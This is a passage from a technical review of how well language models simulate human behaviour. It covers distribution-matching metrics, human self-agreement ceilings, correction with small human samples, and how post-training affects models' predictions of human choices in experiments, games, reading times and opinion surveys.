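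TVD also doesn't account for the order of the answers. It is the same whether a tenth of the customers change from patient to curt or from patient to angry. Wasserstein distance measures how far the shares have to move along a scale, so it is twice as large when those customers become angry as when they become curt. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance to compare models with people on economic games and personality questionnaires.

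### Comparing the spread

The most direct test for narrowing divides the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers. With patient replies coded as 1, curt as 0 and angry as −1, the ratio is 0.67 after reward training. A ratio near 1 does not mean the answers are right, because a simulator that swapped people's shares of patient and angry replies would score exactly 1.

Huang and colleagues therefore also report the gap between the model's mean and the human mean, in human standard deviations. Over nine tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged a gap of 0.26 but a ratio of only 0.53, while Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, averaged 0.38 and 0.93. Rankings also depend on the measure. Of 20 models, Centaur came 18th at predicting individuals and 2nd at matching distributions, while Claude Opus 4.6 came 3rd and 9th.

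A ratio below 1 may partly reflect the task the researchers set. Most of these tasks ask the model to predict one person's answer from that person's traits or earlier behaviour, and the best prediction leaves out variation that this information can't explain. If the information explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, and the model gives the average answer for each kind of person, its predictions will have half the human standard deviation even when they are as accurate as possible. A ratio of 0.53 is therefore weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems.

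### Text and conversations

Free text has no fixed list of options to compare, so researchers have to construct one. MAUVE, a score for comparing two collections of text, does this by converting each reply into a list of numbers with a text encoder and grouping similar replies into clusters. P and Q are then the shares of human and model text in each cluster. The method mixes them into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes two divergences. D(P‖R) is large when the model misses kinds of text that people write, and D(Q‖R) is large when it writes kinds that people rarely do. Since R contains some of both, neither divergence is infinite. Varying λ between 0 and 1 traces a curve through the points

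( exp(−c · D(Q‖R)), exp(−c · D(P‖R)) )

where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve, and it reaches 1 when the cluster shares match.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses MAUVE to compare simulated users' turns with real ones, drawing eight continuations for each conversation. MAUVE compares whole collections, so shuffling the simulated turns among the conversations would not change the score, even though few of the turns would still make sense in their new places. The score also misses any difference that MAUVE's text encoder does not capture.

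Kang and colleagues add a test based on likelihood. If a model has learned how people write, human text should be about as predictable to it as its own text. For the airline simulator with exact shares, the entropy of its own replies and its cross-entropy on real customers' replies are both 1.03 nats. After reward training, the entropy falls to 0.63 nats and the cross-entropy rises to 1.28. The test can detect an overconfident simulator, but passing it doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate, since the equal-thirds simulator also passes, with 1.10 nats for both.

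For whole conversations, Zhou and colleagues measure how often simulated and real customers do things such as write politely, express uncertainty or give order numbers. They compare the two rates, M for the model and H for people, with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 4.2% of simulated replies and 20% of real ones are angry, the score is 35. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so 1% against 2% gives 67, and so does 40% against 80%. It doesn't show whether the simulated or the real rate is higher, and it can miss that simulated customers vary less than real ones. If half of all real customers are polite in every turn and the other half never are, a simulator whose customers are all polite in half their turns scores 100.

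Averaging these scores gives four components: communication style (D1), information sharing (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). Word lists and text patterns identify the features only approximately. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that D4 can count reactions unrelated to an agent's mistake.

They also check whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with real ones. They sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, which they define as the agent's average success rate across all the simulators, and calculate an expected calibration error:

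ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |simulated success rate in bin b − human success rate in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in a bin and N is the total number of tasks. If the agent succeeded with 80% of simulated and 60% of real customers in every bin, the error would be 0.20. Opposite errors on tasks in the same bin cancel out, so the error can be low even when the agent succeeds on different tasks with simulated customers than with real ones.

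A last component, Eval, compares the ratings that people and models give to the same conversation. It is 100 · (1 − MAE), where MAE is the mean absolute difference after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

A good average can hide a poor component score. The simulator with the highest index, 76.0, scored 45.1 for communication style. Calibration scores ranged only from 78 to 90 across the 16 simulators in the main results, so this component raises every simulator's index but does little to distinguish between them.

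### Human ceilings

People do not always give the same answer twice, so it may be unfair to expect a model to match every answer. Some researchers therefore ask participants the same questions again later and divide the model's accuracy by the participants' agreement with themselves. Hullman and colleagues cite two studies that did this. In one, models built from interviews predicted the interviewees' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the interviewees reproduced them two weeks later. In the other, the figure was 88% for behavioural economics experiments.

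Dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers raises the score when that rate is below 100%. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model correctly predicts 68% of all answers, its adjusted score is 85%. But a rule that always guesses the most popular answer, and is right 60% of the time, would score 75% after the same adjustment. Readers need both the model's raw accuracy and the rule's score to judge the 85%.

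Self-agreement is also not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose each airline customer varies from day to day, with the same 50, 30 and 20% chances of being patient, curt or angry. Customers would then match their earlier reply only 38% of the time. A model that always predicted patience would be right 50% of the time, which is 132% of their self-agreement rate.

For distributions and conversations, the natural upper limit is how well one group of people matches another. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups carry out the same 165 tasks. The groups reached an index of 92.7 when scored against each other, so the best simulator's 76.0 should be compared with 92.7 rather than 100. For communication style alone, the groups scored 87.4.

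Huang and colleagues estimate a comparable limit without recruiting anyone new. They repeatedly draw random samples from their human responses, with replacement, and measure how far each sample is from the original data. This gives the distance that chance alone would produce. The best model's distance from the human data was on average 4.6 times as large. That multiple depends on the number of participants, because a larger human sample would reduce the chance distance but leave the models' errors much the same.

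Models can outperform some human baselines. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions and rate books. The workers' estimates had an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.250 from the real answers, while GPT-4's best result was 0.204. People are bad at guessing what others think, particularly when those others belong to the opposing party. The researchers point out that nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

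### Getting a distribution out of a model

All the distribution measures need the model's response distribution, which researchers can obtain in several ways. They can read the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and the other options as its next word. They can collect many separate answers, or have the model write a long sequence of answers in one response. They can also ask it to state the percentage of people who would choose each option.

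Meister and colleagues compared token probabilities, sequences of 30 answers and stated percentages on the same questions. These are the average distances from the human answers for three of their five models, all post-trained:

| TVD, lower is better | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
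| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The ranking of the three models reverses when they are scored by token probabilities instead of stated percentages, with GPT-4 moving from best to worst. The differences are much larger than the margins of error, which are below 0.01. By token probabilities, all three also do worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.363.

A simpler test shows that missing knowledge is not the only cause. Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from that probability, while its stated percentages and its sequences of 30 flips were much closer. In the survey test, flattening the token probabilities with temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, greatly improved GPT-4's score, lowering it from 0.550 to 0.273, but hardly helped Llama 3. GPT-4's probabilities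 were evidently too concentrated, and Llama 3 must have had some other problem as well.

Small samples add error to the measured match. In Meister and colleagues' data, 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, by chance alone. Even the exact airline simulator, polled only 30 times, would typically have a TVD of about 0.10 and an S of about 40. More samples reduce this noise, but they cannot recover answers that the model almost never gives. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama 3.3 70B named only two destinations when asked 300 times for a single one, but 35 when asked once for a full distribution. The full distribution was broader, but the comparison does not show that it was more accurate, because the reference was the model's own stated distribution rather than the choices of real travellers.

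In SimBench, Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but ask post-trained models to state percentages. To justify the difference, they tried both methods on several post-trained models. Stated percentages scored much higher for every one, and token probabilities often gave scores far below zero.

This supports Hu and colleagues' choice as a way of getting the best from each model, but the choice complicates any comparison between a base model and its post-trained version, because the method changes along with the training. If they had used token probabilities throughout, post-training would have looked far more harmful. Stated percentages also test forecasting rather than role-play. A pollster can use a good forecast directly, but a developer who needs a simulated customer to talk to an agent also needs a separate program to draw each customer's attitude from the forecast,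 which the model then acts out.

### What can distort a comparison

A model may have seen the human data during training. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because most of their sources are data files that web-scraping tools can't easily read, and the task requires percentages for a group, not individual answers. They add that even the best models score about 60 on the US opinion questions most likely to be in the training data. These arguments are stronger against wholesale memorisation than against partial leakage, because polling organisations routinely publish percentages for the whole population, and some of SimBench's sources already come as percentages.

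The surest way to keep human answers from leaking into the predictions is to make the predictions before those answers exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this with an annual survey of Baltimore. The researchers built simulated respondents from the 2025 answers, predicted the results for 22 questions in the 2026 survey, and registered those predictions before anyone had answered. They then compared the predicted means, variances and relationships between variables with the new answers. Because the 2026 respondents were a new sample, the comparison tests predictions about the population, not about individuals.

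The score also depends on the prompt. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), one question asked Americans how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The simulated average was off by 31% when the prompt gave only demographic details, and by 20% when it also included a persona based on each respondent's earlier answers. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one have fitted the prompt to the human data, so they need fresh human answers to get an unbiased score.

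Using a language model as the judge brings back the problem the scoring was supposed to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated an agent considerably more human-like than people did after talking to it. Kang and colleagues cite work in which training a simulator to score well with a model judge lowered the probability it assigned to real people's replies.

Averages can hide errors about particular groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of leisure and business travellers, and 70% of the leisure travellers and 30% of the business travellers are patient. A simulator that makes half of each group patient gets the overall share right but is 20 points off for each group. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, 25% of the simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats. Showing the models real answers to five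 similar questions greatly reduced the gap. In SimBench, asking models to simulate a specific group lowered scores most for groups defined by religious practice, though Hu and colleagues had deliberately picked questions on which groups differ.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A good score in one setting doesn't guarantee a match in another, so researchers can collect a few human answers to the question they are studying and use them to correct the simulation. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference.

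Suppose an airline wants to know what share of its customers are patient. It simulates 10,000 customers, and 78% of them are patient. It then records the replies of 100 randomly chosen real customers, of whom 52 are patient, and simulates those same 100 people, of whom 79 are patient. The simulator was 27 points too high for these 100, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 27 = 51%. Krsteski and colleagues write the general formula as

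estimate = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

where ŷ is a simulated answer, y a human one, N the number of simulated people and n the number of real ones. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses it fully. For a fixed λ, the model's bias cancels out on average, because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus. This requires the real respondents to be a random sample of the population that the researcher wants to describe.

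The correction removes bias from even a terrible simulator, but it only saves money if it also makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the estimate is

λ² · Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

compared with Var(y)/n for the human answers alone. When N is very large, the best λ brings it down to (1 − r²) · Var(y)/n, where r is the correlation between people's real answers and the simulated answers for the same people. With an r of 0.5, 100 human answers would be worth about 133. A simulator with exactly the right shares that assigned replies to customers at random would have an r of zero and add nothing. So this use of simulation depends on predicting individuals, even though the goal is a figure for the whole population.

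Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on one question about diet and two about opinions, using four fairly small models. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86%, depending on how the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned the models. With 100 human answers and a λ chosen to minimise the variance, the error fell to between 2.8 and 5.4%. The 100 human answers alone would also have been free of the model's bias, so the simulation contributed only extra precision, equivalent to adding between one and seven respondents per hundred on average, and 14 in the best case. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

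Krsteski and colleagues advise researchers with a limited number of human answers to use most of them to correct the final estimate rather than to fine-tune the model. This correction does not change the simulated answers themselves. A corrected estimate of customers' patience may help an airline decide how many staff to hire, but the simulated customers it uses to test its automated agent will still be too patient.

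## Laboratory tasks and games before and after post-training

The most direct test of how post-training affects imitation is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same records of human choices and compare how well they predict those choices. Two large studies did this in 2026, and both found that post-training usually makes the predictions worse. Their results seem to conflict, however, for economic games and for choices between gambles.

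### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues put out a public call for data and assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session, from the instructions to the last response. In one experiment, participants saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but mistakenly rejected "seaplane". A good model of this person has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

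The models read each transcript up to a response and assigned a probability to what the person did next, so late in a session they had seen many of that person's earlier choices. The researchers scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a test set of a tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to 100. They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo, three families of open models.

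The base model predicted people's behavior better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison. The average decline, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the best score, 1.557 nats, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what people actually did.

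Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, but losses of this size can reflect a noticeable change in behaviour, because d divides the loss by the spread of the scores, and scores for individual responses vary a lot. In the airline example, reward training with β = 2 halves the share of angry replies, from 20 to 10%, yet NLL rises by only 0.07 nats and d, calculated over individual replies, is 0.12. Small losses also add up across responses. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant, and losing 0.07 nats on each would make a participant's full record about 6,000 times less probable. Many different changes could produce the same d, so the airline figures give only a rough sense of scale.

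The gap is larger in newer models. For instruction-tuned models it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now removes more of what the base model had learned about people, at least in the Qwen family. A new chatbot may still predict people as well as an old one did, because the base models improved over the same period.

The loss appeared in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. On reasoning tasks, they suggest, base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and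 training for correct answers then overwrites them. Both explanations fit the pattern, but the study didn't test either.

Prompt format doesn't explain the gap. The researchers gave every model the transcripts as plain text, without the chat template, the markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Post-trained models did even worse with their templates.

### Are post-trained models just more predictable?

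Binz and colleagues found lower accuracy after post-training in all three model families, on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Greater determinism alone would not lower accuracy, so it can't be the only cause of the worse NLL, though it is unclear how much it accounts for. One way to find out would be to flatten each post-trained model's probabilities with temperature scaling before calculating NLL. Any remaining gap could not be due to overconfidence alone.

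### Repeated games

Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models from 23 families, each pair consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- bargaining (1,788 decisions), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that may lose value each round;
- persuasion (3,180), in which a seller describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whatever the quality;
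- negotiation (1,182), in which a buyer and a seller exchange price offers and can leave to deal with someone else;
- repeated matrix games (3,900), in which two players choose between two options at the same time, for ten rounds.

There were two matrix games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

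The human players all faced language models. In the first three games they saw only a name, such as "Alice", while the matrix-game players knew that their opponent might be artificial. The data therefore show how people respond to a model's play, which may provoke less bluffing or retaliation than another person's would.

Each prompt described the game and its history and ended with a half-finished record of the next decision. The researchers took the model's probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to one. They then correlated these predictions with what people did and judged the model with the higher correlation to be the better predictor.

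| | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Four games and 120 model pairs give 480 comparisons, of which 235 passed two filters. One filter removed a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions. The other removed a comparison if both models had a correlation below 0.3. Base models won 380 to 100 without the filters, a ratio of about 4:1, and the filters raised it to about 10:1.

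Shapira and colleagues put the odds of such a result arising by chance at less than one in 10⁴⁰. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, some pairs share a base model, and every pair predicts the same human decisions. Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is stronger evidence than the calculated odds.

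The base models' advantage, which the win counts don't measure, varied by game and model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, it grew only from 0.04 to 0.11. Still, few base models had a correlation above 0.45 in bargaining.

Some post-trained models had negative correlations, meaning they tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people rejected. In bargaining, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after. If post-training had only pushed each probability closer to 0 or 1, the order of the predictions would have stayed the same and the correlation should not have changed sign. This is further evidence against determinism as a complete explanation.

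In the main test, Shapira and colleagues gave each model its usual format, with plain text for base models and a chat template for post-trained ones. To check whether this favoured the base models, they repeated the comparison using plain text for both, and base models won by 5.0 to 1. When both used the chat template, which the base models had never been trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. The difference in format therefore does not account for the base models' advantage, although it affects its size.

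Rewording the prompt made little difference either. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, including prompts to predict what a participant decided, to act on gut feeling or to maximise personal gain. Post-trained models won only six of 106 comparisons when told to maximise personal gain, which suggests that they were not losing merely because they play a polite assistant by default. Four other wordings produced too few usable answers to test, mostly because base models stopped giving a recognisable decision without the half-finished record.

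### One-shot games and lotteries

Post-trained models matched people's choices better than base models did when there was no history to follow. Shapira and colleagues tested 2,416 one-shot matrix games of 12 types, using about 93,000 human decisions, and post-trained models did better in every type. They also did better on 1,001 lottery problems. Around 30 people per problem chose between gambles such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

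The same reversal appeared within three of the repeated games. In the first round, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. Of the first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is too large to attribute to chance, but the contrast with later rounds is clear in all three games.

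Shapira and colleagues expected this pattern from a normative bias. To test that explanation more directly, they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Suppose two friends each get 2 points for meeting at their own favourite café, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In one equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers used this kind, in which players choose each option with a fixed probability.

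Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. The post-trained model was closer to the equilibrium than its base model in 59 of 76 pairs. Post-training therefore seems to make these models' predictions more like textbook game theory.

However, that norm differs from what raters approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, but a rater who values fairness would presumably prefer them to cooperate. A move towards the equilibrium may come more from training on correct answers, or from textbook examples, than from preference training.

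The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in the one-shot games, and none reaches 0.2. The filter described for the study would have excluded every pair, yet 71 remained. The 57 to 14 result should carry little weight until someone explains this discrepancy, which doesn't affect the first-round or lottery results.

The lottery result varies widely between models. With post-training, Llama 3.1 8B's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67, while Qwen2-72B's fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Across all 32 Qwen pairs, the base model was ahead in 21 and the post-trained model in eight, with three ties. Base models with a correlation of at least 0.7 nearly always beat their post-trained versions. Selecting base models for their high scores favours them somewhat, but the pattern suggests that post-training mainly helps models that did the task badly beforehand.

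Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training can't simply have destroyed knowledge about people, because post-trained models would then have done worse than base models everywhere. They leave open which part of a game's history gives base models their advantage. Base models may be better at continuing a player's pattern. That might explain their advantage in persuasion or the matrix games, but it can't explain bargaining. A bargaining game ends when someone accepts, so a player's earlier decisions are all rejections and don't reveal when an acceptance will come.

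### Models that expect people to be rational

Studies without base models also provide evidence of excessive rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles. It compared predictions by Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 with the human choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

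People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the human choices. Results were similar when the model made the choice itself. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o was less rational than people. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with the human choices. The same post-trained model can therefore be more or less rational than people, depending on whether it reasons before answering. An analysis of another model, GPT-4-Turbo, suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities when it answered immediately. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

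In a second experiment, models and people saw someone choose between sets of sweets and judged how much that person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Earlier psychological research had found that people also assume others choose rationally. A model can therefore match people's expectations of each other while mispredicting their behaviour. This matters for preference training because a rater may find the rational choice more believable than the one people usually make. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models for matching people's expectations and for predicting their behaviour.

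Newer studies find a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models chose the option with the highest expected gain unless the prompt told them otherwise. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn by trial and error which of four card decks pay off. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested scored higher than people, learned faster and chose more deterministically.

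Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on economic and financial decisions. Larger and more advanced models answered questions of preference more like people do, but often gave the rational answer to questions of belief, such as how probable an event is. This difference may arise because questions of preference have no single correct answer for training to reward. These studies do not isolate the effect of post-training, because newer models also differ in size and pretraining data.

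Matching human choices doesn't prove that a model reaches them in the same way. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes this point about its results, in which models chose consistently but by different mechanisms from people.

### Reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. Psycholinguists measure a word's unpredictability by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives the word. They first predict reading times from simple features such as word length and frequency, then add surprisal and measure how much the fit improves.

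Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, did this for 26 models, using one set of eye-tracking data and one set from readers who revealed a text word by word. They also tried two versions of entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the word. The tuned model did worse than its base version in 19 of 34 comparisons and better in the other 15. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly got worse, while Falcon mostly improved.

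This result is weaker than the usual claim that base models predict reading better than tuned models. The case against tuning is stronger after accounting for how well each model predicts text. Among base models, those that predict the next word worse predict reading times better, apparently because the best models assign low probability to too few words. Tuning made most models worse at predicting text, so it should have improved their fit to human reading times. Instead, tuned models fit worse than expected from the base models in 32 of the 34 cases.

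Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be the cause, since Falcon had only supervised tuning. But one of the two GPT-3.5 models also had only supervised tuning, and it got worse on both sets of data. The score may also depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) calculates surprisal at every layer, instead of only the last, to see which fits human reading best.

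Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, reach the opposite conclusion after comparing the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. They tested the models on subject–verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of everyday events. Unlike reading times, subject–verb agreement has a correct answer, and most people get it right, so a model that becomes more correct on such a task also becomes more human-like.

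### Why the two large studies seem to disagree

Binz and colleagues found the smallest loss from post-training in economic games, while Shapira and colleagues found base models far ahead in such games. This is partly because Shapira and colleagues counted wins, regardless of how narrow they were. In the repeated matrix games, which come from a study also included in Psych-201, the base models' lead was consistent but small.

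Psych-201 also includes the study that supplied the one-shot games. Its economic-games category therefore combines tasks on which, based on the two studies, we would expect post-training to have opposite effects. The average effect across these tasks could be close to zero even if the effect on each was substantial.

The disagreement over gambles comes partly from how tasks are labeled. The reasoning category in Psych-201 contains tasks such as logic problems, judging arguments and spotting fraudulent emails. Choices between gambles belong to a separate category, risky choice. Post-training also made predictions less accurate in that category, so some disagreement remains.

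The choice of measure could account for some of it. In this invented example, people choose between gambles A and B in three problems, and two models predict the share choosing A:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Correlation | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 60% | 30% | | | |
| Cautious model | 55% | 60% | 48% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Overconfident model | 99% | 90% | 2% | 0.95 | 1.03 | 70% |

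The overconfident model scores better on correlation, the measure Shapira and colleagues used, but worse on NLL, the measure Binz and colleagues used. Similarly, with real data in the study by Liu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but also raised its mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160.

The results also depend on whether a test scores groups or individuals. The lottery test compared each prediction with the share of about 30 people who chose a gamble, which averages out individual differences. Psych-201 scores each person's every response and shows the model that person's earlier choices, which the lottery prompts didn't include. If base models make better use of history, as the repeated games suggest, they should have an advantage on gambles in Psych-201 that they lack on isolated lotteries. Researchers could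 check this by scoring only the first choice in each Psych-201 session, and by scoring the lotteries with NLL on individual choices.

Measures and aggregation probably can't explain all the results, because accuracy in Psych-201 fell as well. So far, the evidence that post-training harms prediction is strongest for long interactions and individual responses. Post-training may help predict the average choice in a simple, isolated problem, depending on the model.

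### Which stage of training is responsible

Neither study isolates the effect of preference training, because most of the model pairs differ by several training stages. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few developers release a model at each stage, which has held back research on the question.

The Olmo models are an exception, but their labels can be misleading. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 7B starts from a checkpoint already trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Both this version and the reasoning version later go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Since both have had reasoning training, comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The reinforcement learning stage also has no KL penalty, so the tilt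 formula for RLHF doesn't describe it.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested the Olmo 3 models at these stages on choices between gambles. It found no systematic change from either preference training or the final reinforcement learning, and suggests that supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the difference between the instruction-following and reasoning versions. This is evidence against the view that preference training makes models excessively rational, but it comes from one model family and compares post-trained models with each other, not with their base model.

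Which training stage does more harm to prediction may also depend on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor (roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text) of OLMo 2 models as they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%. These figures measure the variety of stories, so a similar test on human choices would be needed to show the effect on prediction.

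All 120 pairs of base and post-trained models in the study by Shapira and colleagues are open, and the largest models have 72 billion parameters. The base models' advantage grew with size within that range. Outside researchers can't check whether it continues to grow in the much larger closed models that people now use most, because the companies don't release the base versions.

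## Survey answers and the spread of opinion

With most laboratory records, researchers test whether a model can predict what one person does next. A pollster instead needs the share of people who give each answer, and most opinion questions have no correct answer. Researchers can also include closed models in survey comparisons, because anyone can ask a chatbot what percentage of people would choose each option.

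### The first polls of language models

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They scored the match on a scale from 0, the greatest possible Wasserstein distance, to 1, a perfect match.

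All 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, resembled the public less than davinci, an older base model. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

| Match with | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
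| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Santurkar and colleagues report that the opinions expressed by OpenAI's tuned models shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The shift was only relative, since text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the base model davinci did, but the drop was larger for conservatives. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers resembled those of a public in which every liberal or moderate gives their group's most common answer. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. A tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like that company's base models,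 so human feedback doesn't always produce the same shift.

The wording of a question also sways real respondents. For example, they tend to agree with a statement when the question begins "Wouldn't you agree". *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. In some pairs, the second version had a change that sways people, such as a leading phrase or a reversed list of options. In others, the second version had only scrambled or mistyped letters, which don't affect people's answers.

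The RLHF versions of Llama 2 mostly reacted less than the base versions to the changes that sway people's survey answers. But they reacted more strongly to misspellings in 23 of the 29 cases where both versions reacted, and the effect was 81% larger on average. No model reproduced all five human reactions tested. A good match with people's opinions did not predict a good match with these reactions, so a model that correctly estimates the share of people choosing each answer may still fail to reveal a leading question in a draft questionnaire.

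Both studies measured how a model answers when it takes the survey itself. Later tests of GPT-4 by Meister and colleagues showed that near-certain answers don't prove that a model lacks information about disagreement. Such answers are still a problem for anyone simulating a crowd of respondents, because each respondent has to give an answer rather than a percentage.

### Forecasts for 20 datasets

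In SimBench, Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models for forecasts and read the probabilities of the answer letters from base models. The benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, such as American crowd workers, and 6,343 about narrower groups. The participants came from more than 130 countries. A uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 100.

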